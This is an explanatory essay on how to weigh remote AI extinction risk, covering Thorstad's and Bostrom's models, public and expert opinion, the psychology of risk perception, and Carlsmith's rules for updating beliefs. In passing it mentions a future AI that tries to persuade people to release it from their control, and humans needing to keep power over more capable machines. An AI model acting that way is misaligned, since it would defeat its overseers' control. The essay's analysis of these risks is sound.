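The programme would cost $1,250 for each expected life saved. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. The programme looks like the better buy on these figures, but its cost is calculated from three invented inputs. If each input is three times too high, the true cost is 27 times greater, or about $34,000 a life, which is far more than the bed nets cost.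 We can estimate a voter's chance of making a difference from past elections, but there are no past AI catastrophes we could use to check an estimate of a researcher's chance.

Actions can also backfire. A new safety method might make a company confident enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back. If a researcher has a three in ten million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a two in ten million chance of helping to cause one, their work reduces the risk by only one in ten million on net. People in the field disagree about which projects do more harm than good, so it is uncertain whether some projects reduce the risk at all.

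Even so, counting only people now alive protects the calculation from the mugger. He succeeds by promising a bigger prize, but here the prize can't exceed eight billion lives. Whatever he claims, any action with less than a one in eight billion chance of making a difference saves less than one life in expectation.

### What changes if future generations count?

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. In a 2013 paper that Thorstad criticises, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, which makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) would then be worth a hundred million lives. With so much at stake, extremely small chances of making a difference start to dominate every other concern.

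Thorstad's main objection is that anyone saved from one catastrophe still has to survive all the others. In *High risk, low reward* he uses a simple model in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same chance of extinction, *r*. If we survive this century, we can expect 1/*r* centuries in total, counting this one. That is 5 centuries if *r* is 20 per cent and 1,000 if it is 0.1 per cent. Suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. Our chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the cut is worth

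*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is to begin with. It is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. One point is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20 per cent, and 0.5 centuries when it is 2 per cent.

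If each century contains ten billion lives and the risk stays at 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk by one in a million is worth 0.000001 × 5 × 10 billion = 50,000 lives, compared with the earlier result of 8,000. On Bostrom's figures, the same cut would be worth ten billion lives.

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. On this view humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end once people learn to manage their new technologies. Thorstad works out the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period and much lower afterwards. The results are in centuries of human life:

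| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value is large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

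Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that societies will spend more on safety as they get richer, driving the risk towards zero. Thorstad answers that safety technology can also create risks, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. A comment under his online post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that the model's result depends on safety research reducing risk exponentially, and fast enough.

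He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, which is the most important case for our purposes. AI that did what people wanted could help them prevent wars and pandemics, so getting through its arrival safely might lower the risk for a very long time. But if Stuart Russell is right that humans would have to keep power over more capable machines forever, the danger may return with every new generation of AI.

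Nobody has to be sure which of these is right. Someone who gives just a 1 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, worth 160 centuries, should count it as 1.6 centuries. That is 16 times the 0.1 centuries that the same cut is worth if the risk stays at 20 per cent. This reply works, but most of the value then comes from an outcome that the person thinks is 99 per cent likely not to happen. With a longer imagined future and a smaller probability, this would become the mugger's argument again.

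Thorstad also argues that common estimates are inflated because they treat a huge achievement as a small one. Bostrom's 10<sup>−8</sup> is a change in the total risk over ten million centuries. To have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to cut the risk to about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20 per cent that many pessimists believe in, and no action taken today is likely to reduce the risk that far.

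Thorstad shows how much such choices matter with a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against engineered diseases and similar threats. In the most favourable of the estimate's three versions, the programme would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a 20 per cent risk per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. When he also assumes that the programme reduces the risk only in this century, it rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best health charities save a year of life for about $100.

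These objections seriously weaken the claim that preventing extinction is worth astronomically more than anything else. They don't affect the figure of 8,000 lives, because that calculation counts only people who are already alive.

### The cost of not building it

So far the calculations have assumed that avoiding AI does no harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that it could be extremely harmful, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might be able to save most of them. He is replying to people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

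Bostrom's first model counts only the interests of people now alive. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. That gives a life expectancy of roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

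(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. A year's delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, so the delay costs about as much as it gains. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

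| Risk if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and it needn't be long if progress is very fast. In a more detailed model, safety improves fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can finally test it. Bostrom therefore tentatively advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. He says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

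The 97 per cent result is about averages, so it is a weak guide to what people should accept. The inequality would also hold if AI was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, which hardly anyone would agree to. Bostrom's later models give more cautious results because they assume that people care less about very distant years and dislike gambling with their lives, but long delays still seldom come out best.

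Much also depends on the 1,400 years. If ordinary medical research or less capable AI could slow ageing, it could make sense for people to wait much longer, as Bostrom acknowledges. He also leaves future generations for later work. In a 2003 paper, he showed that counting them can justify very long delays, because the loss from a few extra decades of waiting is small compared with the loss of the whole future. But counting them doesn't always rule out the gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, from 2021, weighs the danger of launching AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, and finds that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. It also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks, which matters if they are the ones deciding.

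The model implies that older people should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less time to wait. Haggstrom, who gives his age as 58 in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. People evidently care about more than their own life expectancy. Still, Bostrom's argument shows why the bar for attention has to be separate from the limit on acceptable risk, because a 5 per cent chance of extinction is far above Price's bar and yet worth accepting in some of these models.

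### Do remote dangers crowd out present ones?

Richards and colleagues argue that making the prevention of extinction a global priority would take effort away from work on the harms of surveillance, disinformation and AI's effects on workers, because governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems. The Nature editorial made a similar complaint, and added that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation.

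*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this argument into steps and finds little evidence for most of them. Investment in AI did rise along with talk of extinction, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Politicians have not ignored present harms either. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The paper accepts that concern about extinction may distract somewhat from present harms, since work such as cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, but readers can check the paper's examples.

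In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how 10,800 people in the United States and Britain responded to headlines about AI. In three online experiments, some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. In the first and third experiments, the headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought much more likely throughout.

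One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to draw much of it away from other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that such warnings have not led to lasting public engagement, while concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

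However, the experiments had people read a few headlines, so they leave the argument about limited money and staff largely untested. A regulator can't give the same inspector two full-time jobs, even if people can worry about two things at once. The conflict will be more serious for some measures than for others. Research on detecting manipulation by AI helps against today's fraud and might also help against a future system that tried to persuade people to release it from their control. Richards and colleagues describe a real conflict over limits on the open release of AI models, which might keep dangerous systems from spreading but could also make it harder to see how companies' models work or to prevent monopolies.

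## Why is a remote danger hard to take seriously?

Someone can agree that a 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion lives justifies a great deal of effort, and still not feel worried enough to make any. Carlsmith has written about this gap between his gut and his head. Psychologists have offered several explanations, many of which Yudkowsky (2008) covered in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a survey of decades of experiments that looked for errors that might distort how people judge such dangers. Although he was already worried about AI, he included several errors that make people exaggerate risks. Some of the ideas psychologists have used to explain neglect of distant dangers have done badly when other researchers repeated the experiments.

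### Learning from experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students in Israel chose between gambles for small amounts of real money. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 points. The second option is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points (0.1 × 32). Half the students read the odds. The others had to learn about the options by pressing two buttons, one for each option, as often as they liked before choosing.

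Among the students who read the odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss rather than risk the larger one, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned by pressing buttons. Only 25 students in each group faced this problem, but the results of the other five problems also fitted the idea that people give rare events too little weight when they learn from experience.

One reason is that people often stop before they see a rare event. The typical student pressed each button about seven times, and a 10 per cent event has a 0.9<sup>7</sup> = 48 per cent chance of not happening in seven tries. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) discuss the objection that unlucky samples explain the whole effect, and that the students drew reasonable conclusions from what they saw. They think unlucky samples are only part of the explanation. But unlucky samples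 alone can make people underestimate rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, two-thirds of people with 40 years of experience will never have seen it, and nobody has ever seen human extinction.

Experience of small disasters can mislead people too. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where people refused flood insurance even when it was heavily subsidised, and treated the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. Dams and levees stopped the small floods, so people took fewer precautions. The rare large floods then did so much more damage that average yearly damage rose. Minor AI incidents could have a similar effect if people conclude that all future ones will be minor.

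### Large numbers of deaths

In one study that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked people how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seemed to base their answers on a mental picture of a bird covered in oil, which is the same however many birds there are.

Human deaths have more effect, but less than one might expect. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, describe people's response to *N* lives at risk as

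*R* = *X* × *N*<sup>*b*</sup>,

where *X* is the response to one life. If every life counts equally, *b* is 1. In a study of drinking water, a risk about 600 times larger made people willing to pay only four times as much, which implies that *b* is about 0.22. Someone who responded to all deaths like that would care only about 1.7 times as much about eight billion deaths as about 800 million.

The size of this effect depends on how researchers ask the question. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that people thought saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer people were in danger. Saving 4,500 refugees seemed better in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies with 4,799 people. The result held in both attempts at one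 study but reversed in all three attempts at the other. People are often insensitive to numbers, but no single formula describes how they respond.

Extinction would also prevent future lives. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Most of them chose the first difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version of this question, thought the second was greater, because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.

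Other participants answered modified versions of the question. The table gives the percentage who agreed with Parfit:

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
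| People die, but any survivors' descendants will have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

The majority's answer to the basic question isn't necessarily a mistake. With eight billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and killing everyone else would add 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths should say that the first difference is greater. But agreement with Parfit roughly doubled after a short reminder about the future, which suggests that many people hadn't thought about future generations, rather than that they had decided those generations don't matter.

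### Does distance make a danger abstract?

Construal level theory is a popular explanation for why people neglect remote dangers. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, unlikely, or happening to people unlike themselves. A year before a friend's wedding, you might think about love and celebration, but the day before, you might think about what to wear and how to get there. If the theory is right, an AI catastrophe that seems both unlikely and decades away should seem especially abstract, and people might not prepare for something so vague.

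In a 1998 study, 32 participants imagined doing everyday activities either tomorrow or next year, then chose between two descriptions of each activity. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, and the effect was large (*d* = 0.92). The average person in the "next year" group would have chosen more abstract descriptions than about 82 per cent of the "tomorrow" group.

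*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment and tested the other kinds of distance, using 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. The effect of time shrank to *d* = 0.08. People who imagined next year chose, on average, only about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19. The effect of likelihood was *d* = 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Distance in space had no clear effect either. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers accounted for some descriptions sounding more pleasant than others.

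Defenders of the theory blame the failure on how the project tested it. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply, cites inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions, and reports a new study that did find an effect of time. Inattention alone doesn't seem to explain the failure, because Calderon's team got similar results after excluding everyone who misremembered the instructions. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a separate project that repeated 20 published studies of the theory with larger samples. Of those 20 replications, 19 failed.

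Distance may still make people care less about a danger. They may prefer benefits that come sooner, or expect someone else to deal with the danger later. But there is now little reason to think that people neglect AI risk because improbable things seem abstract.

### When people exaggerate

People also overestimate dangers, especially ones they can easily picture. In early studies that Yudkowsky cites, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also wrongly thought murder killed more people than diabetes. Their mistakes closely matched how often newspapers reported each kind of death.

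A specific danger can seem worse than a general one that includes it. Business students about to travel to Bangkok said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and $7.44 for the entire trip. The last policy included everything in the other two, but the danger it covered was harder to picture clearly.

Extra detail can have the same effect even when money depends on the answer. Researchers described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green added at the start. Of 125 students, 65 per cent bet on the longer sequence, although it can't appear without the shorter one appearing too. The added green made the longer sequence look more like what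 the die would produce.

Fear can also make people give little weight to how likely something is. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance. When the danger was a painful electric shock, the typical answers were $7 for a 1 per cent chance and only $10 for a 99 per cent chance.

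Films about killer robots might make an AI catastrophe seem more likely than it is. Yudkowsky complains that journalists bring up *The Terminator* as if it were a historical example. But he points out that reassurance can also be too detailed. If somebody says that AI will be safe because companies will test it, governments will regulate it and engineers will be able to switch it off, each detail makes the story more convincing, but if safety depends on all three, each also adds a way for it to fail.

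Liking a technology can make it seem safer. In another experiment, information about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power lowered people's estimates of the risks, even though it didn't mention risk. People who find AI useful may therefore worry less about it, whether or not it is safe.

### What arguments do to opinions about AI

AI Impacts tested its own arguments in four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, then read an argument and estimated it again. In the main poll, of 500 people, 65 per cent gave the same answer both times, 20 per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 per cent.

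That poll left out counterarguments. When AI Impacts included them, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. The second species argument raised estimates less than arguments about people misusing AI or failing to keep up with it. An argument from expert opinion did worst, possibly because it gave an expert estimate of around 5 per cent and many participants had already given a higher figure.

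The participants may not have been weighing the arguments at all. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI would contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument that AI might threaten humanity.

Experts were also hard to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or training in AI. Each read one of three warnings about technology or, for comparison, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Only 87 reached the questions that followed, and their opinions hardly changed, whichever text they had read.

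Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21 per cent of the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it less well were more likely to think the risks were overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. People may also read more about AI because they already worry about it. Many experts had mixed views, with 77 per cent agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent saying that people generally overstate them.

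The public readily accepts that human extinction is possible. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from 2022 to 2024 in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, was 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These figures deserve caution because people's answers to such questions can change enormously with the format.

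Yet Americans who ranked eight goals for society put preventing extinction sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another of the surveys, the median American said that the chance of extinction would have to be 30 per cent before preventing it should be society's top priority. In the same survey, 63 per cent agreed that it should already be the top priority when the question didn't mention any competing goals.

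Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. Before asking about human extinction, they asked some participants how likely the destruction of a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This question lowered the threshold those participants gave for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they ranked extinction against other problems much as before. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. That didn't change their priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent.

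Some people may doubt that anyone can do much about extinction, or think that people who are suffering now have a stronger claim to help. Both views are reasonable, and neither depends on the probability of extinction, so they may explain why changing the numbers had so little effect.

### Is a sceptical gut feeling evidence?

A feeling that a catastrophe won't happen is evidence against it only if people are less likely to feel that way when one is really coming. Suppose 90 per cent of people feel safe when there is no danger, and 80 per cent feel safe when there is danger. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of danger, and then notices that they feel safe, should lower that estimate only to 9 per cent.

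An experienced engineer's feeling about a bridge is much stronger evidence. If she feels confident about 90 per cent of sound bridges and only 10 per cent of faulty ones, her confidence should reduce a 10 per cent chance of a fault to about 1 per cent. She has learned from bridges that turned out to have faults, but nobody has had that kind of practice with species losing control of their future.

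Most adults have heard clever arguments for investments, diets and political predictions that turned out to be wrong, so they have some reason to distrust a long argument with a startling conclusion. That distrust deserves more weight than the feeling that nothing like this ever happens.

Feeling certain is a poor guide to whether you are right. In a study that Yudkowsky quotes, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90 per cent of the time. That should worry anyone who is sure that AI can't threaten humanity or that it will destroy us.

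Yudkowsky calls this research "dangerous knowledge" because people are tempted to use it only against other people's opinions. Showing that people would ignore a danger even if it were real doesn't show that it is real. Similarly, someone's fear of AI may come from films they have watched and still be justified.

### Who gets the credit for prevention?

Even officials who take a remote danger seriously may have little reason to act on it. If a dam has a one in 1,000 chance of bursting each year, the chance that it bursts during an official's four years in office is about 0.4 per cent. If 250 officials responsible for such dams all skipped repairs, about 249 would leave office with money saved and no disaster. Anyone who paid for repairs would have to justify the expense, and could rarely prove that they had prevented anything.

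Schubert and colleagues mention the argument that societies spend too little on preventing catastrophes because people who don't pay for the protection can't be excluded from it. A country that spent billions on making AI safer would protect every other country as well, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the others.

People also look to each other to decide whether there is an emergency. In a 1960s experiment that Yudkowsky describes, smoke came into a room from under a door. People who were alone reported it 75 per cent of the time. If three people each had that chance of reporting it independently, at least one would do so 98 per cent of the time, but groups of three reported it only 38 per cent of the time. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, the real participant reported it only 10 per cent of the time. Executives and ministers who are reassured by each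 other's calm about AI could make the same mistake, although sometimes other people are calm because they know there is no danger.

Institutions can be designed to make up for what individuals don't feel. *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay on genocide by the psychologist Paul Slovic, argues that because large death tolls don't move people, societies need laws that require a response. Slovic admits that the Genocide Convention of 1948, which was supposed to do this, has not been effective. Institutions can also have reasons to exaggerate dangers, since a frightening story attracts readers and an alarming report may help a safety organisation raise money.

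The threat of blame gives officials some reason to prevent ordinary disasters, but not human extinction, because nobody would be left to hold an inquiry. In an experiment based on a real court case, participants considered whether a city should have paid someone to watch a drawbridge that might become blocked and cause a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 24 per cent thought it needed to take precautions. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city was negligent. The second group's judgment is unfair to the city, but an official who expects to be judged that way has a reason to hire the watchman.

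## How should belief change as a remote prospect comes nearer?

When a much better AI system comes out, some people who had dismissed the dangers of AI try it and start to worry. Carlsmith described this pattern in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, a 2023 essay published soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He did not object to people changing their minds because the progress surprised them. But many had expected AI to keep improving, and some could have predicted that seeing the improvement would frighten them. Anyone who can predict that has a reason to be more worried already.

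### Today's credence as an average

Carlsmith imagines someone thinking about GPT-6, a model that did not yet exist. This person gives an 80 per cent chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10 per cent. Their credence today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

In general, your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might hold later, each weighted by how likely you are to hold it. If that average were higher than your present credence, you would expect to learn that the danger is greater than you now think, and you could raise your credence somewhat today.

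It is easy to break this rule without noticing. With no such model in sight, the same person might feel little fear and guess that the risk is 20 per cent if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10 per cent if it isn't, which averages 18 per cent. Carlsmith shows how that could cost them money. Suppose they agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, for $30, on condition that GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. At 20 per cent the ticket is worth $20, so the deal looks profitable. But when the model arrives their credence jumps to 50 per cent, and they have to sell for $30 something they now value at $50. (He sets aside the problem of collecting on such a bet.)

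### How far can a credence climb?

The averaging rule also limits how much more worried you can expect to become. Suppose your credence is *p*, and *q* is the chance that it will ever reach *k* times *p*. Imagine writing it down the first time it reaches that level, or at the very end if it never does. The average of the numbers you might write down has to be *p*. The cases where your credence reaches *kp* contribute at least *q* × *kp* to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So

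*q* × *kp* ≤ *p*, which means that *q* ≤ 1/*k*.

Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should therefore think there is at most a 50 per cent chance that their estimate will ever rise to 2 per cent, and at most a 10 per cent chance that it will ever rise to 10 per cent.

The limit is strict for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith uses the example of one in five million, a figure Thorstad once gave, though Thorstad came to think even this was too high and doubts that anyone can estimate the risk properly. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1 per cent. If seeing an impressive new model would raise their estimate to 1 per cent, they must think such a model is extremely unlikely. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99 per cent sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1 per cent chance that their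 estimate will ever fall to 99 per cent.

People who are waiting for a signal can also make this mistake. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk below one in 1,000 and plans to keep it there until a leading journal publishes the argument for it. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a paper, and reading it would raise the sceptic's estimate above 1 per cent, that possibility alone adds more than 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% to what the estimate should be now, so the sceptic's present estimate is too low.

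### Changes you can see coming

The rule constrains the average of your future credences, but you can still predict which way your credence will probably move. If you are 99 per cent sure who won an election and are about to open a newspaper that reports the result, there is a 99 per cent chance that your credence will rise to 100 per cent. There is also a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to zero, so the average remains 99 per cent.

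Someone who thinks an AI disaster is improbable can still think their estimate of the risk is likely to rise. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a dangerous technology arrives, and a 4 per cent chance of disaster if it does. The risk is 2 per cent now, and will be 4 per cent if the technology arrives or zero if people give up on it. Carlsmith gives an example, suggested by the researcher Katja Grace, in which a rise is more likely than a fall. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign to that effect after one mile. You should expect to see no sign and to raise your estimate to 10 per cent, while still expecting to live.

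But if a disaster can happen only when the technology arrives, learning that it has arrived can multiply your estimate of the risk by at most 1 divided by the chance you gave to its arrival. That limit is 2 in the first example and 1.25 in the boat example. A passenger who sees no sign and raises their estimate from 8 to 50 per cent has either learned something else about the waterfall or never really believed the 10 per cent figure.

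Carlsmith found this fault in his own 2021 estimate. He had put the risk by 2070 at 5 per cent and the chance that the relevant AI would become possible at 65 per cent, which implied a risk of about 8 per cent if it did. He realised that he expected to be more frightened than an 8 per cent risk would warrant once he faced machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion.

### The asteroid that reached 3 per cent

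Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a local area. At the end of December, its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 was about 0.1 per cent. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the chance rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5 per cent the next day, 0.28 per cent the day after, and 0.004 per cent within a week of the peak.

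The estimated chance of impact rose because astronomers had narrowed down where the asteroid could go, not because its course had changed. Early on, they could place it only somewhere in a region millions of kilometres long, and the Earth took up a tiny part of it. As the region shrank, the Earth filled more of it. Scientific American compared this to watching a bullet fly towards a target. As it becomes clear that the bullet will land near the middle, the bull's-eye takes up more of the area where it could land.

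A simple model shows why the risk was likely to rise at first and even more likely to collapse eventually. Suppose the asteroid will pass through one of 1,000 equally likely places, one of which is the Earth, so the risk is 0.1 per cent. Each night's measurements rule out a tenth of the remaining places. There is a 90 per cent chance that the Earth remains, which raises the risk by a ninth, and a 10 per cent chance that it is ruled out, which cuts the risk to zero. The expected risk therefore stays the same, although a rise is nine times as likely as a fall. After 33 nights about 31 places remain, and if the Earth is still one of them, the risk is just over 3 per cent. Only about one such asteroid in 32 reaches this level of risk, in line with the 1/*k* limit, and about 97 per cent of those that do will miss.

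Astronomers expected this. On the day of the peak, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), which put the probability at 2.8 per cent, wrote that the rise was "an expected result" and that the probability would quickly drop to zero if the Earth left the shrinking region. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the observations that caused the drop came from some of the largest telescopes on the ground. It also describes a similar alert in 2004, when the probability for the much larger asteroid Apophis reached almost 3 per cent for a few days, until astronomers found older images of it in an archive. The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose and fell more slowly. It reached about 4 per cent before the asteroid faded from view, and new observations in 2026 ruled out an impact, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact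 the Moon* reports.

The 3 per cent estimate was right for the measurements available in mid-February, even though the asteroid was never going to hit us. The probability people assign to an AI disaster can likewise rise for years and then collapse, so a run of increases doesn't mean that certainty of disaster comes next. But the uncertainty about the asteroid shrank almost eight years before the possible impact. With AI, people may not be able to tell a large danger from a small one until it is very close.

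### Gut against head

Astronomers changed their figure when they had new measurements, but people's fear of AI can change even when they have learned nothing unexpected. Carlsmith laughed when he first heard about the risk in 2013. Later he found the arguments convincing, but they felt unreal. He could easily picture nuclear war or a plague, but when he asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing people, the colleague answered "whirling knives". At the time, he thought his lack of a gut reaction might be a sign that his reasoning was wrong.

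He now gives his gut reactions less weight, because he has found himself surprised by things he had predicted. In April 2023 he read a paper in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. He suddenly felt more inclined to believe that we live in a computer simulation, though he had already been almost certain that somebody would soon build something like this. Grace similarly argues that the Second World War would have seemed abstract to people in 1935, but that this had no bearing on how bad it would be.

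A later feeling isn't always more reliable than an earlier one. Someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, and they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith grants this, though he generally trusts his future self, who will know more. He reasons the same way about reassurance. If he one day meets a very advanced AI and finds that it isn't so frightening, that will be evidence that he is too worried today. But a calm reaction can also be unfounded, because people get used to new machines quickly.

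By the averaging rule, a person who is calm now and expects to be terrified later, without learning anything new, is making a mistake at one time or the other. The rule doesn't determine which feeling is mistaken. It helps to ask what you would learn from seeing the machine that you wouldn't learn from an accurate description. A person with a fear of flying learns almost nothing about crashes by boarding. Someone who uses a new AI system for a week may learn a good deal about what it can do, but probably much less about whether a more powerful one would be safe.

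### Steady drifts and repeated swings

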